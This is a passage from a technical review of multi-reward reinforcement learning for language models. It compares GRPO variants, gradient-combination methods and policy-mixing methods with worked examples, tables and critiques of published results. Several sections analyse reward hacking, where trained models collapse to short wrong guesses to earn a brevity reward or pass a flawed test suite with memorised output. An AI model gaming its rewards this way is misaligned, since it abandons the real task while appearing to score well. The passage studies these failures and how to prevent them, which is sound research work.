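GRPO divides by the square root of this quantity, so the size of an advantage depends on how the terms are correlated (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *CorrGRPO*). Take two terms that each have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the total has a standard deviation of 1.95, and a response one point above the mean gets an advantage of 0.51. If the correlation is −0.9, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the same one-point lead gives an advantage of 2.24, over four times as large.

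Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful but argue that terms with large ranges dominate it. In their example, four responses have three rewards. The first two have a correlation of 0.98, but the third accounts for 91% of the total variance, so the strong correlation hardly affects the divisor. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the correlation $c_{kl}$, and a small constant ε prevents division by zero:

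$$A_i^{\text{Corr}} = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l c_{kl}} + \varepsilon}$$

In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, which makes every advantage in the group 1.7 times as large. All responses to a prompt share this factor, so CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's ranking of the responses and the ratios between their advantages. It can't break a tie between a working program and a failing stub, or reduce how much a term with a wide range influences the ranking. It only changes how strongly each prompt counts in the update.

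Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on a weighted sum of seven code rewards, including successful compilation, passing all tests and running speed. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at every size. On 228 held-out LeetCode problems, the largest model passed 24.1% with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with GRPO. The smallest model passed 4.0% and 3.1% respectively, a difference of two problems.

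The reason for these gains is unclear, because CorrGRPO also changes the overall step size. The all-tests reward has a weight of 0.6, so if half of a large group passes and the other rewards don't vary, GRPO divides by 0.3 and CorrGRPO divides by 1. CorrGRPO's advantages are then less than a third as large. A fixed divisor would also shrink them, so comparing CorrGRPO with GRPO cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the correlations.

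### What separate normalisation restores

GDPO starts with the same formula as MO-GRPO and then normalises the result over the whole training batch:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i^{\text{MO}} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A^{\text{MO}})}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A^{\text{MO}}) + \varepsilon}$$

The advantages in each group already average zero, so normalising them across the batch only divides them all by the same number. This keeps them from growing as a developer adds reward terms, and Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without it. But it doesn't change the ranking of the responses, so GDPO and MO-GRPO with equal weights always agree on which responses should gain probability.

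The table applies each method to the two-response example. The GDPO column leaves out the batch step, which depends on the other prompts.

| Profiles of the two responses | Totals | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 0, 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 0, 2 | ±0.71 | ±1.00 | ±1.41 | ±0.50 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | 1, 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 |
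| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GDPO doubles the advantage when one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither. GRPO without the standard deviation does the same, so this example is no evidence that GDPO is better than the simpler change. In the last row, one response is only correct and the other is only brief, and every method gives both the same advantage. With two binary terms, GDPO gives zero advantages in a group of any size if every response earns exactly one reward, because the two normalised terms are exact opposites. The terms also cancel in a three-response group of this kind that Liu and colleagues cite as an example of GDPO giving non-zero advantages.

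When the group is more varied, separate normalisation does break ties, though not necessarily in favour of the better response. Applied to the four programs in the first section's example, it gives these advantages (again before the batch step):

| Program | Tests | No warnings | Length | GRPO | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clean, but long | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.78 | +1.23 |
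| B: a short stub that fails the tests | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.78 | +1.50 |
| C: correct, but long and insecure | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| D: fails on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.31 | −2.23 |

The failing stub now scores higher than the clean working program. Two programs pass the tests but only B meets the length limit, and dividing by a term's standard deviation makes a rare success worth more than a common one. Early in training on hard problems, correct answers are often rare, so the same division increases the reward for correctness. But the method does not distinguish the primary reward from auxiliary ones, so a rare auxiliary success gets the same boost.

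### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 4,000 tool-calling examples, with four responses per question, for 100 steps. The correctness reward compares tool names, parameter names and parameter values with the reference calls. The format reward requires the output to contain all the necessary fields in the right order. They repeated the training five times with each method and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

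| | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For the 3B model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. The benchmark figures are averages without a measure of spread, so the 0.6-point difference may be due to chance.

The 0% is the most striking figure, because GRPO without the standard deviation distinguishes more reward combinations than ordinary GRPO does. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. A more specific cause may be that correctness can vary by 6 points and format by only 1. If all four responses in a group are equally correct and only one has the right format, GRPO gives that response +1.5. If the responses differ only in correctness and only one is correct, GRPO also gives that response +1.5, even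 when the gap is the full 6 points. Without division by the standard deviation, the two advantages are +0.75 and +4.5, so groups that differ in correctness dominate the batch.

A weak signal would explain why the policy did not learn the format, but not why the rate fell from 4.7% to zero. Something in training must have pushed against the format, perhaps because responses that ignored it were more often correct. Either way, GRPO's division by the standard deviation was protecting the smaller term here, even though it makes different totals harder to distinguish.

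### Mathematics with a 4,000-token limit

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues used one reward for a correct final answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, sampling 16 responses of up to 8,000 tokens for each problem. Under both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, it began to decline again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

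This late decline looks more like optimiser instability than a policy finding an easier way to earn reward. The length score was already nearly perfect, so it did not visibly improve as correctness fell, and the longest responses were getting longer.

On AIME, the hardest benchmark for the model, the results were:

| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
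| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

GDPO recovered almost all of the accuracy that GRPO had lost on this benchmark. It improved on the original model in length, with most responses under the limit, but not in accuracy. On the other four benchmarks, its accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the original model's.

GDPO's accuracy advantage over GRPO was smaller for the larger models. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it was 3.2 points for the 1.5B model, 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.7% before training, 54.6% after GRPO and 56.9% after GDPO, so most of the loss remained. But the model gave fewer overlong responses after GDPO than after GRPO on every benchmark.

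Liu and colleagues do not report repeated mathematics runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. They also did not train a model on correctness alone, which would have shown how much the length reward lowered accuracy. In further runs, they varied the weight of the length reward, made it conditional on a correct answer, and trained on code.

### Why MO-GRPO collapsed in another study

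Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO in the brevity experiments of the previous section, and it collapsed just as the plain average did. Pass@4 was 0.151 for the 1.7B model and 0.217 for the 4B model, compared with 0.138 and 0.220 with the plain average, and both models wrote answers of about 9 tokens. Li and colleagues estimated the noise in their held-out results at about 0.02, so normalisation made no detectable difference.

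MO-GRPO also failed with the other auxiliary rewards. When negative answers earned a reward, its pass@4 was 0.033 and 0.021. When fast programs earned a reward, it scored 0.148 and 0.372, slightly better than the plain average but below the untrained models.

These runs did not test GDPO. Li and colleagues summed the normalised terms and used the result directly, without the batch step. Their mathematics set-up also differed from Liu and colleagues' in several other ways:

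| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | GDPO | MO-GRPO, no batch normalisation |
| Models | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Length reward | Up to 4,000 tokens | Under 200 tokens |
| Longest response in training | 8,000 tokens | 512 tokens |
| KL coefficient | 0.0005 | None |
| 4B model's accuracy before training | 94.6% on MATH, 63.7% on AIME | 4.9% |
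| 4B model's responses within the limit before training | 89% on MATH, 29% on AIME | 1% |

The length limits and the starting accuracy probably explain most of the disagreement. Both studies used a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With 4,000 tokens, the model could already solve most MATH problems within the limit, so the same approach earned both rewards. With 200 tokens, almost none of its responses qualified, and a bare guess was by far the easiest way to earn any reward.

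Plain GRPO did not collapse with the 4,000-token limit either, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 93.9% on MATH, the same as with GDPO. Liu and colleagues' mathematics results therefore show that separate normalisation can reduce a moderate loss, but not whether it prevents the near-total collapse that Li and colleagues produced.

The missing batch step is a less likely explanation. The step can steady training by controlling the size of the updates, but a short guess that gains probability under MO-GRPO also gains it under GDPO, which includes it. Running GDPO with the 200-token reward would settle the question.

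Hu and colleagues, who did not develop GDPO, tested it in their coding experiments. Its average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. This result is much weaker than GDPO's best results in mathematics, but the seven coding rewards overlap heavily, which may leave less for separate normalisation to correct.

Chance also affects these outcomes. In Li and colleagues' brevity runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the plain average led to concise reasoning, while MO-GRPO collapsed to bare answers. A third rule also collapsed, even though its advantages are mathematically identical to those of the plain average. Since two equivalent methods reached opposite results on the same model, one run each of MO-GRPO and the plain average cannot show whether MO-GRPO does worse.

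### When the starting policy decides

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO the auxiliary-favouring behaviour wins from any starting point. Their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because the proof relies on equal total rewards getting equal advantages. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately, so equal totals can get different advantages.

Suppose correctness and brevity never occur together, and a group of eight contains five brief wrong answers, one long correct answer and two responses that earn no reward. GRPO gives all six rewarded responses an advantage of 0.54. MO-GRPO gives the correct answer 1.27, over three times the 0.37 it gives each brief one. But the advantages of the five brief answers add up to 1.86, so brevity still gains more than correctness. Li and colleagues prove that if both behaviours always earn their single reward, MO-GRPO ends up with whichever was more likely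 at the start.

The outcome changes when some responses can earn both rewards. Imagine a large group in which nearly every response comes from the primary-favouring behaviour, with a primary success rate ρ of 0.9, and a single response comes from the auxiliary-favouring one. The table gives that response's average advantage for two values of the compatibility η:

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
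| Share of the group earning the auxiliary reward | 10% | 20% |
| Contribution of the auxiliary term | +3.00 | +2.00 |
| Share of the group earning the primary reward | 91% | 92% |
| Contribution of the primary term | −2.83 | −2.65 |
| Average advantage | +0.17 | −0.65 |

At the lower compatibility, so few responses earn the auxiliary reward that its normalised value outweighs the likely loss of the primary reward, and the behaviour that favours it spreads. At the higher compatibility, more of the ordinary responses earn the auxiliary reward, which lowers its normalised value, and the behaviour dies out.

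Li and colleagues confirmed this in exact calculations for groups of eight. At η = 0.2, they started with the useless behaviour at 50%, the primary-favouring one at 45% and the auxiliary-favouring one at 5%. MO-GRPO settled on the primary-favouring behaviour, while GRPO moved to the auxiliary-favouring one. When the starting shares were 30%, 50% and 20%, MO-GRPO also moved to the auxiliary-favouring behaviour within 2,476 iterations, even though the primary-favouring one had started ahead.

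The protection also requires the language model to solve most of the problems it tries. A policy close to the primary-favouring behaviour stays there if η exceeds 0.18 when ρ is 0.9, or 0.49 when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 0.75 or lower, the auxiliary-favouring behaviour can take over at every η tested, up to 0.6. The Qwen models in the brevity runs started with accuracies of 5% and 7%, and the theoretical model predicts that separate normalisation will not help at those levels.

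## Can the conflict be settled in the gradients or between separate policies?

Normalisation adjusts the rewards before they reach the model. A developer can also intervene later, by computing a separate gradient for each reward term and choosing an update that suits all of them, or by training separate policies and combining them. Both approaches aim to reduce interference between reward terms, but they leave the terms unchanged, so they don't fix a term that rewards the wrong thing.

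### How one update can raise the sum and lower a term

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of the first reward term is (3, 0) and that of the second is (−1, 1), so the gradient of their sum is (2, 1). A small step along a direction changes each term by roughly the step size times the inner product of that direction with the term's gradient:

$$(2,1)\cdot(3,0) = 6 \qquad (2,1)\cdot(-1,1) = -1$$

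A step of size 0.01 raises the first term by about 0.06 and lowers the second by about 0.01. The sum goes up by about 0.05, so the training log shows progress.

The lengths of the gradients matter as well as the angle between them. If the first gradient were (1, 0), the angle would be the same, but the sum would be (0, 1), which raises the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The second term didn't have to fall in the original case, since a step along (1, 2) raises both terms. For any two non-zero gradients, some direction raises both terms unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

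### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study the same effect through the scores of sampled responses. They analyse an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is its combined score and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The average of reward term $m$ changes by

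$$\Delta r_m = \eta \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(r_m, s)\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

The covariance runs over the policy's own responses to a prompt $x$, and the expectation averages it over prompts. A term improves if responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that term, and gets worse if they tend to score lower. For a weighted sum, this covariance has the same parts as the correlation formula of Ichihara and colleagues. The term's own variance always contributes positively, but negative covariances with the other terms can outweigh it.

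The sign can change during training because the covariance depends on the current policy. In an invented example, correct but long answers earn 1 point, short wrong answers in the right format earn 2, and everything else earns nothing:

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long (1 point) | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong, short, formatted (2 points) | 20% | 60% |
| Everything else (0 points) | 60% | 20% |
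| Average total reward | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Covariance of correctness with the total | +0.08 | −0.08 |

The idealised update leads from the first column to the second. On the way, correctness rises to about 22% and then falls back to its starting value. The covariance shows that it is about to fall further.

In GRPO, the advantage replaces the raw score, and clipping removes tokens that have moved past the allowed range. Lu and Jiang show that a reward term still improves if its first-order gain without clipping is larger than the possible effect of the removed tokens. This condition applies to each update and can fail when many tokens leave the range, especially in responses with large advantages. Their main experiments use REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, without clipping. Repeating them with GRPO and a clipping range of 0.2 gave similar results.

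They also measured the cosine between the terms' gradients. It was mostly non-negative and approached zero during training, so they conclude that terms can interfere without conflicting gradients. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because if no two gradients have a negative inner product, their weighted sum has a non-negative inner product with each of them, and a small enough step along it cannot lower any term to first order. The declines must come from something the cosines don't capture, possibly the minority of negative values (which matter more when one gradient is much longer than another), noisy estimates, steps too large for the first-order approximation, or differences between training and test problems.

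### What the convergence result assumes

The covariance law covers one step and does not explain why some models suffer more interference than others. For that, Lu and Jiang analyse when training reaches the best possible combined score $V^*$. They use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2 \geq \mu \,(V^* - V)$$

If μ is positive, the gradient can vanish only where the score is already the best possible. They derive the inequality from three main assumptions:

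- One response has a strictly higher combined score than every other.
- In any suboptimal policy, no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$.
- The gradient contributions of the tokens in a response all point in broadly similar directions.

The first assumption is unrealistic for the 0-or-1 rewards in their experiments, since many responses can tie for the top score. The second undermines the result itself. The formula for μ is

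$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\, s^* \gamma - 2B\sigma_{\max}\right)$$

where $p^*$ and $s^*$ are the probability and score of the best response, $B$ is a bound on the scores, and γ and $\sigma_{\max}$ describe how the logits respond to the parameters. If no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, a best response of $L$ tokens has a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$. Working this through, the first term in the brackets is at most about $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{L}$, which is always smaller than the second. So μ is negative, and with a negative μ the inequality is true of any function. As stated, the theorem does not establish convergence. A repaired version would still cover only the combined score, and Lu and Jiang themselves note that this can converge while one of its terms gets worse.

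### Using the covariance to set weights

Their method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), turns the law into a rule for changing the weights. After each update it does the following:

1. For each reward term, compute the covariance with the clipped advantage weights of the responses to each prompt, and average over the batch.
2. Smooth this value with a moving average $\bar{c}_m$, in which the newest batch counts for 10%.
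3. Compare it with a target $c_m^*$, which is 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 each for conciseness and clarity.
4. If it is below the target, raise the term's weight $\lambda_m$:

$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + 0.05 \,\max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

This adds little computation because the rewards and advantages are already available. But the weights can only grow. If accuracy's covariance stayed at zero because every response was wrong, its weight would double about every 92 steps without any effect.

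Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B (base and instruction-tuned) and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the Math500 problems, with 16 responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt. The weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity each started at about one third. They compared CTWA with seven other ways of combining rewards or gradients, each of which showed interference on at least one model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CTWA kept the highest accuracy, with competitive conciseness and clarity. On the other two models, a method that treats conciseness and clarity as constraints was slightly more accurate at step 500 but did worse on both. With GRPO, three of the seven kept higher accuracy than CTWA on two models.

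These results are learning curves without final scores, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is. The comparison with an equal-weight sum also favours CTWA, because CTWA's covariance target for accuracy is almost twice the other two. A fixed sum with extra weight on accuracy would have been a fairer baseline.

CTWA responds when accuracy falls while the total reward rises, as long as the policy still samples some correct answers. It does not protect against a flawed accuracy reward. For example, if a test suite accepts a program that prints a memorised answer, CTWA will increase the weight on passing that suite whenever the covariance is too low.

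### Choosing a direction that helps every term

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) searches for an update that improves all terms at once. It mixes the gradients using non-negative weights that add up to one, chosen to make the mixture as short as possible. A small step along this mixture raises every term unless the mixture is zero. In that case the policy is *Pareto stationary*, meaning no direction improves all the terms to first order.

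MGDA usually improves all terms at the same rate, and the term with the shortest gradient has the most influence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, argue that this holds back terms with more room to improve. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its length:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p} \Big\|^2 \qquad \text{with } \alpha_i \geq 0, \; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

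The resulting mixture is the update direction. When every term has a positive weight, the terms improve in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$, so those with longer gradients gain more. For the two-parameter example, the methods give:

| Method | Direction | Inner product with first gradient | Inner product with second gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
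| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.09, 0.15) | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The directions have different lengths, so only the signs and the ratios within a row are comparable. With two terms and $p = 1$, GAPO always gives the two normalised gradients equal weight, because the shortest mixture of two equally long vectors is their midpoint.

The GAPO paper's abstract claims convergence towards a Pareto optimal solution, but its theorems prove only that GAPO finds a direction that improves every objective whenever the policy is not Pareto stationary. A Pareto stationary policy can be useless, as can one on the Pareto front. If a model always earns the brevity reward, the brevity gradient is zero and the policy is Pareto stationary, however inaccurate it is. MGDA would then put all its weight on the zero gradient and stop. GAPO's division is undefined when the gradient is exactly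 zero. When the gradient is close to zero, the division scales it up to full length, even though it may be mostly noise.

Computing and storing a full gradient for every term is expensive in a large model. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the gradients of the last layer to choose the weights, so the guarantee of common improvement no longer covers the whole network. They trained Mistral-7B with PPO on two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts were:

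| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO improved on MGDA in both columns. But the same reward models supplied both the training signal and the scores, so a style of response that they overrated would count as an improvement. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, compared each trained model with the original on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers. The version with $p = 1$ did well on both sets, and clearly better than the version with $p = 2$.

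A variant called P-GAPO lets the user choose the weights and adds the normalised gradients in those proportions. It beat a weighted sum of rewards in most cases when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), and did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. However, the guarantee no longer holds, and with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two-parameter example, the second term falls again.

GAPO can stop a strong gradient from overriding a weak one, so it suits two valid rewards that interfere. It does not detect whether a rising helpfulness score reflects better answers. Its protection against interference may also be limited, since MGDA was one of the seven methods that showed interference in Lu and Jiang's experiments.

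### Correcting gradients without reward models

RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, applies a similar idea directly to human preferences. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and needs no reward model. The DPO loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. RACO has one such loss per objective, and the same pair can have opposite labels under different objectives.

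Let $g_i$ be the gradient of loss $i$ and $w_i$ the user's weight for it. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Find the mixing weights $p_i$ that define the best correction. The aim is to stay within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of the weighted gradient while helping the worst-off objective as much as possible.
3. Clip each $p_i$ so that it does not exceed $w_i$, which gives the correction $\tilde{G} = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$.
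4. Move the parameters against

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}$$

Without the third step, this method would be the older CAGrad with user-chosen weights. The clipping is meant to keep the correction from favouring an objective that the user considers minor.

With equal weights and $c = 0.4$, the two-parameter example gives the direction (0.68, 0.82), which improves both objectives. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the second objective still gets worse, but by less than half as much as with the weighted gradient alone. In both cases the correction consists entirely of the second gradient, so clipping only shortens it, and dividing the correction by its length undoes the change. Clipping alters the direction only when the correction mixes several gradients.

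If the losses are smooth and the step size is small and fixed, the convergence theorem shows that any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. Training on that loss without RACO's correction leads to the same kind of point. RACO can take a different path and end at a different critical point, but the theorem does not guarantee a better one. The proof also works for any correction of bounded length, so the result does not depend on whether the correction resolves a conflict.

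One experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. The shorter summary always won on conciseness, and in 60% of pairs it lost on quality. Each objective's score, from 0 to 1, measured how strongly the model preferred that objective's winning summary in held-out pairs. Qwen3-4B trained with RACO improved on both objectives at every weighting shown, while a plain weighted loss generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense. When the objectives favor different summaries, the two scores for that pair must add up to 1 whatever the model does. Any improvement in their total therefore comes from pairs in which the shorter summary was also the better one. RACO seems to use those pairs well, but it cannot remove the conflict in the others.

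In a second experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two rival methods, across four models and three weightings. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79% and were above 50% in 18 of the 24 comparisons. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half a win. With that many prompts, a win rate must be above roughly 61% to be clearly better than chance, and nine of the 24 are. The value of $c$ also varied by model, from 0.4 to 0.8.

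The main extra computation is a separate gradient for each objective at every step. With two objectives, solving a quadratic equation then gives the mixing weights. RACO has no reward model for the policy to exploit, and it trains on fixed pairs, so the policy does not search for new high-scoring responses. Flawed labels remain a problem. If one objective's labels always favor the shorter summary, the model will learn to prefer it even when it leaves out something essential, unless the quality labels outweigh them.

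### Averaging separately trained models

An older approach avoids training on several rewards at once. Ramé and colleagues introduced *rewarded soups* in 2023. The developer trains one specialist model per reward and then averages the specialists' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k \theta_k$$

Each reward first requires its own full training run. Changing the mix afterwards requires no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one.

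Averaging makes sense only if the specialists have the same architecture and their parameters play corresponding roles. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters may then produce a useless model. Starting all the specialists from the same model helps avoid this. Models on the line between the specialists' parameters must also perform well. If each reward is a concave function of the parameters along that line, the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Concavity is more plausible when the specialists have stayed close to their shared starting point.

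Even when this condition holds, the averaged model can perform poorly. In the table above, the helpfulness specialist scores 9.52 for helpfulness and −11.77 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness specialist scores −7.21 and 13.05. The midpoint is 1.16 for helpfulness and 0.64 for harmlessness, both below the original model's scores, so the averaged model has to do much better than the midpoint to be worth using. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested rewarded soups with these two specialists, and both P-GAPO and the weighted sum of rewards gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups throughout.

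This was a hard test because the specialists were extreme (the harmlessness model refused most prompts). But training on one reward at a time encourages such extremes. A specialist trained only for brevity, for example, earns no reward for solving the problem. Rewarded soups therefore remove interference during training, but each specialist can still exploit its own reward.

### Combining policies as they write

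PRISM, by Liang and colleagues, combines the policies' predictions for each token. It trains one positive policy $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and a single negative policy $\pi^-$ that learns to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. The combined policy is

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) \propto \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(o \mid q)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(o \mid q)^{\gamma}} \qquad \text{with } \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

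where $q$ is the prompt and $o$ the response. In practice, PRISM adds the positive policies' logits with weights $\alpha_k$, subtracts γ times the negative policy's logits, and samples the next token from the result. This is an approximation, because normalising the probabilities at each token does not give the same distribution as normalising once over whole responses.

The derivation starts from a familiar objective. Each ideal positive policy is the current policy μ with every response's probability multiplied by $e^{\eta R_k}$, where $R_k$ is its reward. The negative policy uses a penalty ψ that is large when any reward is low. Substituting these into the formula gives

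$$\pi^* \propto \mu \, \exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma \psi\Big]\Big)$$

So at the ideal solution, mixing policies is equivalent to using a weighted sum of the rewards, with an extra penalty for failing on any of them. The penalty favours responses that satisfy every reward. But it treats the rewards alike, so with equal weights, a response that is only correct has the same value as one that is only brief. The target can therefore reward short guesses, the same weakness that Li, Woo and colleagues analysed in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

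The policies are also less separate than the formula implies, because they share one language model to save memory and differ only in a short learned prefix. The negative policy updates only its own prefix, but every positive policy also updates the shared model, so the positive policies' gradients can still interfere there. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a single one on a tool-calling benchmark, accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 52.6% by the benchmark's own standard, and from 36.2% to 34.4% by a stricter one.

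PRISM's largest gains were in following the required format. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each:

| | Correct format | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 29.7% | 0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 17.0% | 29.5% | 6.3% |
| GDPO | 26.3% | 28.4% | 8.7% |
| PRISM | 81.3% | 33.0% | 28.4% |

Accuracy rose by only a few points, and random guessing would give 25%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the paper reports an overall lead of 8.0 points over the best rival, but the GPQA average used to calculate that lead does not match the three scores it should summarise. Recalculated from those scores, the average is 47.6 instead of 58.45, which reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reported lead is 0.6 points.

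In the tool-calling experiments, adding rewards for format and length left PRISM's correctness almost unchanged, while GDPO's fell. This is useful evidence about interference, but it does not test the brevity shortcut, in which a model earns the length reward by giving up on reasoning. Giving more weight to the length policy made the reasoning longer, so the reward appears to have favoured longer reasoning.

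With three rewards, PRISM runs four copies of each sequence through the model, both in training and in use. Memory and computation grow with the number of copies, although running them in parallel limits the delay. This design lets developers change the weight of each policy after training. One test compared three settings, each of which gave a different positive policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness, format accuracy and reasoning length were each highest when the corresponding policy had the largest weight. If a reward turns out to be flawed, a developer can reduce its policy's weight without retraining, but the shared model will already have learned from that reward.

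## Can better weights prevent the failure?

Most of the runs that collapsed gave correctness and the auxiliary reward equal weight. Giving correctness more weight prevents collapse in some settings, but outcomes can change sharply when a weight crosses a threshold and hardly change otherwise. GRPO can also cancel a weight's effect entirely on prompts that the model cannot yet solve.

### Weights have thresholds

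For a single prompt, the average training reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

This is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest total. Suppose only two responses are possible, one correct but long and the other short but wrong. Correctness has weight $w$ and brevity has weight $1-w$. A policy that gives the correct response with probability $p$ earns on average

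$$p\,w + (1-p)(1-w) = (1-w) + p\,(2w-1)$$

The best policy always gives long, correct responses at $w = 0.51$ and short, wrong ones at $w = 0.49$. No weight makes a 70/30 mixture of the two the unique optimum.

Suppose the model can also answer in a concise style that is correct 80% of the time and within the length limit 60% of the time. This style has the highest expected total reward when $w$ is between 1/3 and 3/4, so changing the weight within that range does not change the optimum. If some response is always correct and within the limit, it is the best choice at every weight strictly between 0 and 1.

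In real training, behavior changes more smoothly than this. Prompts have different thresholds, so changing a weight flips the behavior on some prompts and not others. Runs also stop before they reach the optimum, and a KL penalty makes the optimum change gradually with the weights.

The threshold also depends on how often the model succeeds. If an attempt to solve the problem succeeds with probability ρ, it earns $\rho\, w_P$ on average, while a short guess that is always wrong earns $w_A$. The attempt earns more on average when $w_A / w_P < \rho$. The first section used the same condition to decide whether a drift to short answers counts as a hack. So a developer whose weights match how much they value each objective should get the behaviour they prefer if training maximises the expected sum, which GRPO does not quite do.

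### Why a small weight may not be small

Take a group of eight responses with no correct answer and three brief ones. If brevity has weight $w_A$, three responses score $w_A$ and five score zero. The mean is $3w_A/8$ and the standard deviation is $w_A\sqrt{15}/8$, so each brief response gets

$$A = \frac{5w_A/8}{w_A\sqrt{15}/8} = \sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$$

The weight cancels out of the advantage. Li and colleagues show that when $K$ of $n$ responses share the higher of two totals, each of those $K$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$, whatever the gap between the totals. (They divide by $n$ in the standard deviation; dividing by $n-1$, as in the earlier examples, would give 1.21.) Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, so an extremely small weight would lose its effect, but 0.1 or 0.01 is not small enough.

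One correct answer in the group makes a large difference:

| Group of eight | Weights (correct, brief) | Correct, long | Wrong, brief | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 brief, 5 neither | Any positive weights | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
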